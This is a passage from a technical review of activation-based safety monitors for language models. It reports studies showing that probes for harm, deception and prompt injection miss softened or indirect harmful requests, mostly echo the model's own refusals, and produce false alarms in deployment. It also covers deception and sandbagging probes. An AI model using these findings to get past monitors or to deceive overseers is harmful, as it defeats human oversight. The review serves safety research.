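| HarmBench, a set of harmful requests | Harmful | 0% to 31% |
| AdvBench, another set of harmful requests | Harmful | 0.4% to 43% |
| Harmful requests with the harmful content replaced | Harmless | 8% to 37% |
| The same replaced requests, reworded | Harmless | 83% to 100% |
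| XSTest prompts with alarming words but harmless meanings | Harmless | 20% to 60% |

Detection of harmful requests depended heavily on the probes' training data and did not improve with model size. Probes trained on the ForbiddenQuestions dataset detected at most 7.5% of the HarmBench requests, and none in Gemma-3-27B. Probes trained on a different harmful dataset detected between 10.5% and 30.5%.

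To find out what the probes had learned instead, Wang and colleagues compared them with classifiers that only count words and word pairs. These classifiers scored between 84% and 100% on familiar data, mostly above 95%, so classifying that data did not require a deeper understanding of harm. The team then had GPT-4o replace the dangerous parts of harmful requests while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled most of these sentences harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless sentences without changing their meaning, the errors mostly disappeared, so the probes had been responding to the typical phrasing of harmful requests.

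The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, as harmful. Using other layers or other kinds of classifier did not solve the problem. When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on four of the datasets. The models therefore contained the information, but the training data gave the probes easier ways to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

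These results all measure accuracy at a fixed boundary, so they don't show how much of the failure was in the ranking. On a set of only harmful requests, a probe has an accuracy of zero if every request scores just below the boundary, even if they all score above every harmless prompt. The same probes labelled most Dolly prompts correctly, which is what we would see if the boundary were in the wrong place for the new data. The replaced sentences are stronger evidence of a ranking problem, because the probes scored their harmless content as harmful.

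Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, measured ranking and thresholds separately, using pairs of requests on the same topic. One request in each pair asks for something harmful, like deploying malware, and the other asks for legitimate work, like analysing malware after an attack. Schwarz trained difference-in-means probes for five models on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. Their AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.999 on ordinary prompts but fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the 70 main pairs. At their original thresholds, the probes still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in the pairs, but they also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

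The harmful request scored higher than the harmless one in 83% to 93% of pairs, but this doesn't guarantee that a single threshold will work across pairs. If the harmful and harmless requests score 5 and 4 in one pair and 3 and 2 in another, any threshold low enough to flag the harmful 3 also flags the harmless 4. Part of each score seems to reflect the topic, which both requests in a pair share. Even when Schwarz refitted the thresholds on other pairs, the average of the two error rates stayed between 23% and 33%.

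Schwarz's probes produced few false alarms on XSTest, but Wang and colleagues found false-alarm rates of 40% to 80%. The two studies combined the activations of different tokens and set their thresholds differently, so a false-alarm rate on XSTest probably reflects the particular probe more than probes in general.

Better training data can reduce a probe's false alarms. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied probes that detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the web pages, emails or other text that an AI agent reads. They added matched harmless examples to the training data, such as the same conversation without the injection. Across six open models, this reduced the false alarm rate on conversations without injections from 41–80% to 4–27%. False alarms stayed low in applications left out of training,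 but detection varied with the model and threshold.

### The same probe on a new model

A probe may also have to work on a new version of the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a model trained on reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1. The probes' training data was XSTest, in which harmless and harmful prompts share the same alarming words, so counting words is less useful for telling them apart.

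The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt rotated by 17 to 35 degrees between the base models and their successors. But the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, from values between 0.878 and 0.931 on the base models. On prompts from OR-Bench, a separate benchmark, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. This is good evidence that the ranking changes little between these models, although they all came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families.

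Geometry partly explains why such large rotations reduced the probes' performance so little. If the two groups are equal, round Gaussian clouds, a probe that is off by an angle *θ* keeps a share cos *θ* of the separation between them, or 87% at 30 degrees. The AUROC is then Φ(*d*/√2), where *d* is the separation along the probe in units of the spread and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Losing 13% of the separation lowers an AUROC of 0.90 only to about 0.87. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the angles predicted. Some of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

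The angle also predicted poorly which probes would lose accuracy. This is evidence against using the distance between two models' directions to judge whether a monitor still works.

The thresholds transferred much less well between datasets. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. At the default threshold, where the probe's probability of harm is one half, the base-model probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming, and the probes on the reasoning models flagged 38% to 68% of them.

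The results agree with Wang and colleagues more than their headline findings suggest. On XSTest, the probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On OR-Bench, the advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. A probe can therefore transfer better to a new model than to a new set of prompts, and part of what transfers is its sensitivity to wording that only sounds harmful.

### False alarms in use

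Curated test prompts can make a threshold look safer than it is. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds so that 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly would raise a false alarm, then applied them to real users' prompts. Linear probes on four models flagged 12–26% of these. Resetting the thresholds on those prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but lowered the average share of jailbreak prompts detected from 77–95% to 40–71%.

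With a limit of 1% false alarms, which is more realistic for a busy service, the probes detected only 19% to 42% of the jailbreak prompts, even though their average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.95. AUROC can be high when detection is this low because it counts every pair of harmful and harmless prompts equally, while a strict threshold depends only on the highest-scoring harmless prompts.

Tehabsim and colleagues also tested MTK, a detector that uses distance more directly. At each layer, MTK finds the harmless reference prompts closest to the new prompt and counts how many harmful ones are closer. It then flags prompts with an unusual pattern of counts. In three of the four models, jailbreaks that add a specially constructed string to the request had fewer harmful reference prompts near them than ordinary harmless prompts did. A monitor that treated closeness to harmful prompts as a sign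 of risk would have scored these jailbreaks as safer than the harmless prompts.

How well distance to harmful examples detects attacks depends on which examples are used, and changing them to catch one attack can make detection of others worse. In Llama-3, MTK detected 0.2% of one attack family. After the researchers replaced a quarter of the harmful reference prompts with prompts built like that attack, it detected 100%, but its average detection of the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. In Mistral, similar replacements lowered detection of the other families from 47% to about 10%.

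Monitoring an AI agent makes false alarms more frequent, because a single task can involve many checks. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates that if each check of a safe task has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, ten checks have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of at least one.

Gao's main experiment is closer to premise 3 than most probe studies, because its labels record what the agent went on to do. A Qwen2.5-7B agent read text containing a prompt injection, and the probe predicted whether the agent would carry out the injected instruction in each of ten attempts. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold chosen to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once. For two related monitors, thresholds intended to give 10% false alarms gave 19% and 20%.

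A probe with an AUROC of 0.92 can still miss every failure at a low false-alarm rate. For example, the AUROC is 0.92 if 8% of the safe attempts score above every unsafe one and the rest score below them all, but any threshold with a false-alarm rate below 8% then flags only safe attempts. Gao had required at least 40 unsafe cases in advance and treats 38 as too few for a firm conclusion. Elsewhere, monitors that combined activations with visible text did better. With false alarms limited to 5%, they caught 64% of high-stakes inputs and 72% of the cases in a test of predicting refusals.

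Gao also calculates that an operator needs scores from at least 59 independent safe cases to set a threshold and be 95% confident that it keeps false alarms under 5%. For a limit of one in 1,000, the operator needs nearly 3,000.

### Deception probes

A probe for deception is meant to classify what the model is doing, so it is more relevant to failure than a probe for harmful requests. But deception probes also do worse on new data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five deception probes had an AUROC of 1.000 on familiar data, but the best scored only 0.722 on two new datasets combined.

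The scores behind this average differed greatly between the two sets. On one set, four of the five probes scored above 0.95. In that set, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive examples contained identical answers, and only the system prompt differed. A probe could therefore do well by recognising an instruction to deceive. On the other set, where the answers themselves were deceptive, the best score was 0.706. An earlier probe on a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, had reached 0.964 on that set, so model size may also matter.

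Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, asked whether probes fail because the model lacks the right information or because the probes read it from the wrong directions. They trained a probe in Llama-3.1-8B on role-playing scenarios and tested it on other kinds of deception. These included a trader's report that might hide the use of inside information, where the AUROC was 0.706, and deliberate underperformance on a task, where it was 0.606.

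They then split the role-playing activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Using labels from the new tests, they searched for small sets of components, usually 8 to 15, on which a probe trained only on role-playing reached about 0.93 and 0.83. The role-playing activations therefore contained information that transferred to the new tests, but the original probe relied most on other components.

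A monitor's designer usually won't have labels for future kinds of deception, so Yoo and Skapars also tried choosing components without them. A language model read the role-playing examples at the two ends of each component, described the difference, and rated how likely it was to apply elsewhere. A probe on the 19 top-rated components reached 0.881 on the trader's report but only 0.662 on underperformance. The method clearly improved the first result, but 0.662 is too low for most uses. These results also cover only ranking, in one model with one source of training data, and don't test calibration or thresholds.

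In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) chose directions in advance by contrasting a model's answers under different personas, such as a cover-up operator and a fact-checker. Probes that used only three of these directions ranked new data better for most pairs of training and test sets, but did somewhat worse on familiar data. The improvement held for both deception and sycophancy in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

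*Rift* (2026) reports the most optimistic result. Its probes, trained only on English lies, perfectly separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Probes also transferred between model families and between two ways of getting a model to lie. To compare different models, the method describes each activation by its cosine similarity to 48 shared reference texts, so it relies on a kind of distance. But controls for answer length gave mixed results across model families, and a probe that works on lies told in a role-play or bluffing game may not work on unprompted deception.

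### Probes in production

AI companies already use probes, but they combine them with other checks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, partly because they averaged scores across all tokens. If 10 tokens of a harmful passage score 5 and the other 9,990 tokens of a document score −1, the average is −0.99, almost the same as for a harmless document. The researchers' new designs instead use the highest-scoring token or short passage, and the researchers trained the probes on more varied data.

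They chose each probe's threshold on separate validation data, with the heaviest penalty for false alarms on unrelated requests. The system accepts the probe's decision when its score is very low or very high, and otherwise consults a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Consulting the second model in about 8% of cases gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the second model alone, although the error bars were wide. This arrangement requires the probe's margin to be reliable only at the extremes, which is easier to achieve than calibration everywhere. The methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the defence.

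Anthropic's system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) screens for exchanges that help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It was trained on synthetic exchanges based on written rules about what is allowed. In the main experiments, a larger classifier labelled these exchanges with probabilities, though yes-or-no labels worked about equally well. The linear probe reads every layer and averages its scores over 16 tokens during training, so that a single odd token can't raise an alarm. Training also gives the most weight to the points where the probe is most confident of harm, since a harmful exchange can begin with a harmless passage.

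Cunningham and colleagues set the probe's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real users' chats. About 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts then obtained harmful answers without the probe flagging them. The probe did nearly as well as a separate classifier built from a small language model, using a tiny fraction of the compute. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did, a weakness that XSTest and OR-Bench also revealed in other probes.

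The production version uses the probe to decide which exchanges a second classifier should examine, then combines the two scores. Human testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. No tester found one method that extracted detailed answers to all eight target questions. This is the strongest evidence of robustness for any system that includes a probe, but it applies only to the combined system and to one narrow subject.

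In a month-long test on real traffic that did not affect users, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%. So fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges the probe flagged would have been refused. The second classifier can make mistakes too, but we would expect this ratio when harm is rare and the first threshold is deliberately low. A score above that threshold was a good reason to look more closely, even though the exchange was probably harmless.

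## Harmful requests that the model reads as harmless

A monitor makes a model safer only when it flags a request that the model would otherwise have answered harmfully. Most of the probe tests above give equal credit for flagging requests the model would have refused anyway, so a probe could score well by detecting only requests that were unlikely to get a harmful answer. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured detection separately for the requests a model answered and the requests it refused. This study is the clearest evidence on premise 3 that distance can fail to predict the outcome.

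### One request in three wordings

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and had a language model write an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each. The three versions ask for the same thing and differ only in how openly they state the aim. Two language models checked that the intent stayed the same. Two people also checked a sample of 100 sets, and one judged that the intent was unchanged in 97% of them and the other in all of them. They usually recognised the indirect version as the least explicit, but often ranked the direct version above the blunt one, so the difference between those two is less certain.

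Gemma-4-31B, an open chat model from Google, then responded to each version eight times. Karne counted a request as answered if at least one of the eight responses gave the harmful help, and as refused otherwise. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused the blunt version but answered a softer one for 344 requests, which are said to have flipped. A second model, Qwen3-32B, answered 27 of the blunt requests and 482 of the indirect ones.

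Karne tested whether the indirect requests were simply milder, which would make answering them reasonable. Two automated graders compared the answers with the original requests instead of the softened versions. For 297 of the 344 flipped requests (86%), both graders found at least one answer harmful. Two people who read 200 of the answers judged that nearly all gave usable help with the original request.

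Karne located the requests in Gemma's representation space using a harmfulness direction, the difference between the mean representations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts at the last token of the request. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method. The table gives average projections onto this direction, measured in standard deviations of the projections of 10,000 ordinary user prompts. Karne used 2.1 as the alarm threshold, which only 1% of those prompts exceed.

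| Wording | Requests answered | Average reading, answered | Average reading, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 340 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Direct | 71 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Blunt | 12 | 1.5 | 4.9 |

In all three wordings, the average refused request was above the threshold and the average answered request was below it. Some of the gap could reflect how serious the requests are, because the two groups contain different requests. Comparing each flipped request with itself avoids this problem. The readings for these requests fell by an average of 3.8 standard deviations between the blunt version and the softer one that Gemma answered.

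### What the monitors caught

Karne tested three monitors that read Gemma's activations. One was a linear probe on the last token of the request, and another was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. The third was Latent Guard, from Zhao and colleagues, which uses distance directly. It takes the activation's cosine similarity to the average harmful prompt and subtracts its similarity to the average harmless prompt. Each monitor's threshold flagged 1% of the ordinary prompts. The last column of the table counts the flipped requests that got past the monitor in a version that Gemma answered. The other columns show the results for indirect wording.

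| Monitor | AUROC | Refused requests flagged | Answered requests flagged | Flipped requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% | 270 of 344 |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% | 259 of 344 |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% | 261 of 344 |

The problem is hard to see in the high AUROCs because each one is an average of the AUROCs for refused and answered harmful requests, weighted by their numbers. Gemma answered 53% of the indirect requests, so the attention probe's overall AUROC of 0.92 implies an AUROC of at least 0.85 for the answered ones, even if the probe ranked the refused ones perfectly. The answered requests therefore scored above most ordinary prompts, but only 22% of them scored above the threshold.

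Loosening the threshold to allow 5% false alarms helps, but the three monitors still missed between 130 and 199 of the 344 flipped requests. Anthropic's production probe sent a similar share of traffic, 5.5%, to a second classifier, so using a probe as a first filter would not by itself solve the problem. The results also depend on which ordinary prompts are used to set the threshold. When Karne reset the thresholds on a different collection of user chats, the linear and attention probes missed 326 and 328 of the flipped requests.

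Reading the activations gave no clear advantage over reading the text. Four guards, which are separate models that classify the text of a request, missed between 153 and 321 of the flipped requests. Three of them missed fewer than any of the internal monitors in the table. Combining monitors helped little because they tended to miss the same requests. Of the 21 pairs among the seven monitors, 15 missed requests together more often than if their errors were independent.

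### Recognised harm and risk

The likely explanation is that Gemma refuses a request when it detects enough harm in it. Softer wording makes the model detect less harm, which moves the activation away from the harmful prompts and makes the model more likely to answer. If so, distance to the harmful prompts measures how much harm the model detects, and many failures happen because it detects too little.

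For a prompt with activation *h*, we can write the risk as a product:

P(failure | *h*) = P(harmful | *h*) × P(answered | harmful, *h*).

As *h* approaches the harmful prompts, the first factor rises because the prompt is more likely to be harmful, and the second falls because the model is more likely to refuse. Premise 3 requires their product to rise, so whether the premise holds depends on which factor changes more.

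We can estimate the second factor from Latent Guard's results on the indirect requests. Gemma answered about 29% of the requests that Latent Guard flagged and about 71% of those it didn't flag. So among harmful requests, those nearer the harmful prompts were less likely to end in failure, the opposite of what premise 3 predicts.

Premise 3 can still hold across all traffic, since distance can be informative about risk even if it misses most failures. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 prompts are harmful requests in indirect wording and the rest are ordinary. At the same rates, Latent Guard would flag about 1,040 prompts, and the model would answer 13 harmful requests among them and about 40 among the roughly 99,000 prompts that passed. A flagged prompt would be about 30 times as likely to lead to failure as one that passed, but three quarters of the failures would come from prompts that passed.

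These rates depend on the number of samples. Gemma might have answered some of the refused requests on a ninth or a thousandth attempt, as Llama-3.1-8B did in the study by Angell and colleagues. The comparison is therefore between requests that Gemma answered fairly readily and those it answered rarely or never.

The evidence about Gemma is also correlational, since Karne didn't intervene on its activations. Steering experiments on other models support the causal explanation. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that pushing harmless requests along the harmfulness direction made models refuse them.

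Karne ran a steering test on one of the text guards, Qwen3Guard, using an explicitness direction, which is the average difference between the activations for blunt and indirect wordings of the same request. Qwen3Guard flagged only 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma had answered. Adding one average step along the explicitness direction, with the text unchanged, raised this share to 100%, while a random step of the same length left it at 26%. A direction computed from harmless requests in the three wordings raised it to 96%. After Karne removed the part of the explicitness direction that lay along the guard's own harmfulness direction, a full step still raised the share to 85%.

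This is good evidence that Qwen3Guard treats blunt wording itself as a sign of harm, although it comes from one guard and one kind of intervention. If so, explicitness is a confounder, because it affects both a monitor's score and the model's decision to answer. Benchmarks contain few indirect requests, which makes the confounder hard to notice. Karne's procedure classed only 14 of the 647 original requests as indirect. A monitor that had partly learned to detect bluntness would do well on the original requests, and so would a model that refused them because they were blunt.

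A model can also fail on requests it recognises as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the harmfulness reading stays high. Distance to the harmful prompts could give a useful warning of these jailbreaks. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness reading in most of the models it studied, but the jailbreaks that lowered it most were not the most successful.

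### Judgement or plan

A monitor that reads a model's activations might also be copying the decision it is supposed to check. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, describe a monitor's score for a prompt *x* as a mixture,

*s*(*x*) = *aJ*(*x*) + *bP*(*x*) + *ε*,

where *J* is a judgement of how harmful the request is, *P* is the model's plan, which grows with its probability of refusing, and *ε* is noise. If *b* is large, the score falls whenever a persuasive wording makes the model less likely to refuse. It also rises when the model is about to refuse something harmless.

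We can't calculate *a* and *b* from the scores, because judgement and plan both depend on the same request and usually agree. Mishra and colleagues get around this by comparing models that disagree. For models *A* and *B*, they take the prompts that one refused and the other answered. On these prompts, *π*(*A*,*B*) is the AUROC with which *A*'s score picks out *A*'s own refusals, and *π*(*B*,*A*) is the same for *B*. The disagreement statistic is

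Π = *π*(*A*,*B*) + *π*(*B*,*A*) − 1.

Suppose both models' scores are the same judgement of the request. If that score ranks *A*'s refusals above *A*'s answers 70% of the time, it ranks *B*'s refusals above *B*'s answers 30% of the time, because *A* refused exactly the prompts that *B* answered. Π is then zero. It is positive when each score follows its own model's decisions. For comparison, Mishra and colleagues used a score meant to reflect only the model's plan, the probability that its reply opens with a typical refusal word, and found a Π of 0.45 to 0.49. The test can't detect a plan that all the models share, because that would also give a Π of zero.

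They applied the test to 15 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. On 1,048 prompts, Latent Guard had a median Π of 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the answer. This supports the separation that Zhao and colleagues described, in which the earlier position contains mostly judgement and the later one contains much more of the plan.

The difference shows in one harmless prompt, in which the user asks for synonyms for "happy" to "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, and Latent Guard raised a false alarm only at the end of the request, presumably because of the word "murder". Gemma-3-12B refused it, and Latent Guard raised a false alarm only at the point just before the answer, where its result reflected the model's mistaken refusal.

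### Detection compared with refusal

Mishra and colleagues then asked whether the monitors detect harm better than the model's own refusals do. They used 2,248 prompts with misleading wording, such as harmful requests in persuasive language and harmless requests with alarming words. The median model refused 32.1% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. To make the comparison fair, they set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused.

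The table compares methods that use the model's representation at the end of the request with methods that use only the text. All were trained on the same 2,000 examples per class except Llama Guard 3, a guard model that was trained separately. The figures are medians over the 15 models.

| Method | What it reads | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | Activations | 0.65 | 24.1% |
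| Linear probe | Activations | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Weighted counts of words and word pairs | Text | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | Text | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 0.81 | 39.5% |

The word-count classifier ranked the prompts better than the published version of Latent Guard did in every model. The linear probe did about as well as a similar classifier that used sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a small separate model. So the activations at the end of the request gave little information about harm beyond what simple text classifiers could find. Neither Latent Guard nor the probe caught more harmful prompts than the model itself refused.

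Earlier results for Latent Guard were much better. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports 75% accuracy for Latent Guard on persuasive harmful prompts with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. The choice of threshold may explain much of this difference. Mishra and colleagues found that persuasive wording hardly changed how well Llama Guard 3 ranked prompts, but pushed most of the prompts' scores below its usual threshold. When both methods had the same number of false alarms, Llama Guard 3 caught more harmful prompts than the published version of Latent Guard in every model.

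Using activations from just before the answer, the published version of Latent Guard caught 44% of the harmful prompts, while the models refused 32%. It clearly beat the refusals in 12 of the 15 models. Mishra and colleagues give good reasons to think that Latent Guard is mostly a finer measure of the model's decision than the refusals are, rather than a detector of a warning that the model doesn't act on.

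One reason is that refusal directions did just as well. Four methods built to detect refusal caught 40% to 45% of the harmful prompts, and their Π of 0.44 to 0.48 was similar to Latent Guard's 0.42 on these prompts. Another reason is that training probes on more examples of harm made them worse. With 100 examples per class, a linear probe just before the answer caught 8.2 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the refusals did. With 2,000, it caught 2.5 points fewer, and its Π fell from 0.25 to 0.12. If the probe were detecting harm independently, more examples should have helped.

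The same pattern holds across all 38 readers in the study, where a reader is one combination of method, training data and position. Every reader with a Π of at least 0.25 beat the refusals, with a median gain of 4 to 10 points. The readers with a Π of 0.18 or below had a median gain of at most 3 points, and no reader had a Π in between. The readers share data and methods, so they are not 38 independent pieces of evidence, but the split is hard to explain if the gain comes from independent judgement.

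The researchers' rule for labelling refusals also inflates the gain. It counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, so refusals worded differently counted as answers. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that the rule labelled as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals without a listed phrase. For the median model, Latent Guard flagged 94% of the harmful prompts that the model had refused and 18% of those labelled as answered. Its gain comes from that 18%, and the model may have refused many of those prompts too.

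This doesn't account for all of the gain. The audit covered supposed answers in general, and when Mishra and colleagues read the openings of 12 that Latent Guard had flagged, three or four complied outright. Measuring how much real compliance Latent Guard detects would require labels based on the full replies. For monitors that read the end of the request, better labels would probably make the comparison less favourable, because the model's refusals would count as catching more of the harmful prompts. Karne's results don't depend on a list of phrases, since a language model judged each response, but human checks suggested that it counted too few responses as harmful help.

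A monitor that reads the plan can still give a useful early estimate of whether the model will refuse. It isn't an independent check, because it will tend to pass harmful requests that the model has no tendency to refuse.

### Whether better training data would help

Training on varied wording can largely fix the problem in a text guard. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and tested it on the rest. Before training, it caught 24% of the indirect test requests that Gemma had answered. Training on the requests in their original wording raised this to 42%, and training on all three wordings raised it to 98%. But the guard then flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording, because it had seen indirect wording only in harmful examples. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings to the training data cut these false alarms to 1.1%, and the guard still caught 89%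 of the answered requests.

False alarms on XSTest still rose from 0.4% to 9.4%. Karne also trained the guard on the original harmful requests plus harmless prompts from OR-Bench, many of which are indirect and close to harmful subjects. That guard caught only 4% of the answered requests, apparently because it had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of safety.

The same training might not fix a monitor of Gemma's activations. Qwen3Guard is a separate model that reads the text, and fine-tuning changed its own representations, reducing the gap between refused and answered indirect requests along its harmfulness direction from 0.72 to 0.12 standard deviations. Training a probe leaves Gemma's activations unchanged, so it can help only if those activations still contain information about the harm. Karne didn't retrain any of the internal monitors.

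Other experiments suggest that the activations retain some information about whether a request is harmful. Schwarz trained classifiers on the activations for pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same topic. The classifiers' AUROC was 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs and 0.930 to 0.982 on two other collections. Text-only classifiers trained on similar pairs reached 0.865 to 0.955, so the activations may add something, but much of the improvement came from better training examples. The labels record what each request asks for, and the tests don't show how well the classifiers detect the harmful requests that a model would answer.

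Mishra and colleagues found a clearer benefit from the activations. With 2,000 examples per class, persuasive wording no longer made a linear probe at the end of the request less accurate at ranking harmful prompts. On persuasively worded prompts, the probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the sentence-embedding classifier's, and it improved in all 15 models. The probe was also good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones with alarming words. But with a threshold set for that task, it flagged 59% of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, while the models refused only 4% of them.

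The better probe also relied much less on distance to the average harmful prompt. A probe trained on 100 examples per class, as in the original Latent Guard recipe, had almost the same direction as the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, with a cosine of 0.999. With 2,000 more varied examples per class, the cosine was 0.32. More data therefore helped by training the probe to use other directions, and an activation far from the average harmful prompt could still score as harmful.

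## Predicting attack success and drift from a model's position

Distance to harmful prompts poorly predicted which of Karne's requests Gemma would answer. Other researchers have had more success by fitting an axis to jailbreak outcomes or by comparing personas and whole models instead of single requests. Their results are the best evidence for premise 3.

### The same jailbreak under different system prompts

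An operational state is the condition that earlier context puts a model in before a harmful request arrives. In experiments with system prompts, Park and colleagues built each jailbreak against a default state and reused it unchanged in five other states, each with an assigned personality. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the jailbreaks more successful than they were in the default state. The largest change was in Llama-2-7B, where the success rate rose from 2% to 58% under the conscientious personality.

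A different jailbreak method succeeded 16% of the time on the same model with or without conscientiousness, so the trait is not dangerous in itself. Ordinary job descriptions also changed the success rate. Park and colleagues tried 15 role prompts that people had shared online, and the rate on Llama-2-13B ranged from 4% for a performance engineer to 64% for a philosophy tutor, compared with 14% by default. Such effects are hard to guess from the wording of a system prompt, so a measurement inside the model would be valuable if it predicted them better.

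To find an axis, they put 50 jailbroken requests to Llama-2-13B in each of the six states and recorded the activation at the last input token, just before the answer. They labelled each of the 300 activations by whether the jailbreak succeeded, trained a logistic regression probe on the labels, and used the probe's weight vector as the axis. In cross-validation, which tests a probe on examples left out of its training, the AUROC was between 0.971 and 0.976, depending on the layer.

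The probe makes a prediction for each prompt before the model generates any text. The success rates imply 56 successes among the 300 cases. A score that depended only on the system prompt would have an AUROC of about 0.67, so the probe must also have distinguished between requests.

However, the same 50 requests appeared in all six states. The researchers describe their cross-validation as stratified, which normally means they balanced the groups by outcome, not by request. A request in the test group probably also appeared in the training data in another state, so the probe could have learned which requests were easy to jailbreak. The results by layer fit this explanation. The AUROC was 0.971 at layer 4 of 40, where the model has done little processing, and 0.974 at layer 32.

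### What six averages can show

Park and colleagues also averaged the projections for each state. These averages had a correlation of 0.94 with the success rates, so states further along the axis tended to have higher success rates.

That figure is imprecise because it comes from only six points. Under the usual assumptions, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.99. The success rates were 6%, 14%, 14%, 18%, 22% and 38%, and the highest, for a personality high in openness, accounts for 63% of their variance. The points also depend on wording. The agreeable personality had a 6% success rate, but ten paraphrases of it averaged 18.4%.

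A bigger problem is that the researchers fitted the axis to outcomes from the same six states. Suppose that successful jailbreak attempts have an average projection of 2 and failed ones −2. A state where 38% of attempts succeed then averages −0.48, one where 6% succeed averages −1.76, and the other states fall between them in order of success rate. Any probe that separates successes from failures well will tend to produce this pattern. The correlation is therefore mostly a consequence of the high AUROC and adds little evidence beyond it.

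Averages can hide errors about single prompts. On Llama-2-7B, the probe's AUROC was lower, at 0.908, but the correlation between average projection and success rate was 0.98.

The 15 role prompts were a better test of the axis from the personality states. When Park and colleagues applied the axis to them, the AUROC fell to 0.890 and the correlation to 0.61. The axis accounted for about 37% of the variance in success rates, down from 88%. Fitting a new axis to the role prompts raised the AUROC to 0.943 and the correlation to 0.85, so the first axis probably reflected something specific to personality prompts.

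An AUROC of 0.89 on unfamiliar system prompts is still a good result. But the model, the attack method and the requests were the same as before, so the test doesn't show that the axis would work for new requests or new jailbreaks. The researchers also don't claim that the axis has a causal role. A system prompt could change both the model's position and its response to a jailbreak without the first change causing the second.

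Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) report a related pattern in a much larger sample in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. Prompts less aligned with the refusal direction were easier to jailbreak, while similarity in meaning between prompts predicted success only weakly.

Some projections are measured after a failure has begun, so they don't predict it. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned a model to adopt an evil persona, then measured projections onto that persona's direction. Successful jailbreaks had higher projections than failed direct requests. But the paper averaged the activations over the response, when the model was already writing harmful text. The two groups also contained different kinds of prompt, so the gap may not reflect success alone.

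### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built an axis without using any labels for harm. They asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a leviathan. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under five different system prompts. A judge model removed the answers that were out of character, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest. The axis at each layer is

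*v* = (average activation as the default assistant) − (average over the fully acted roles).

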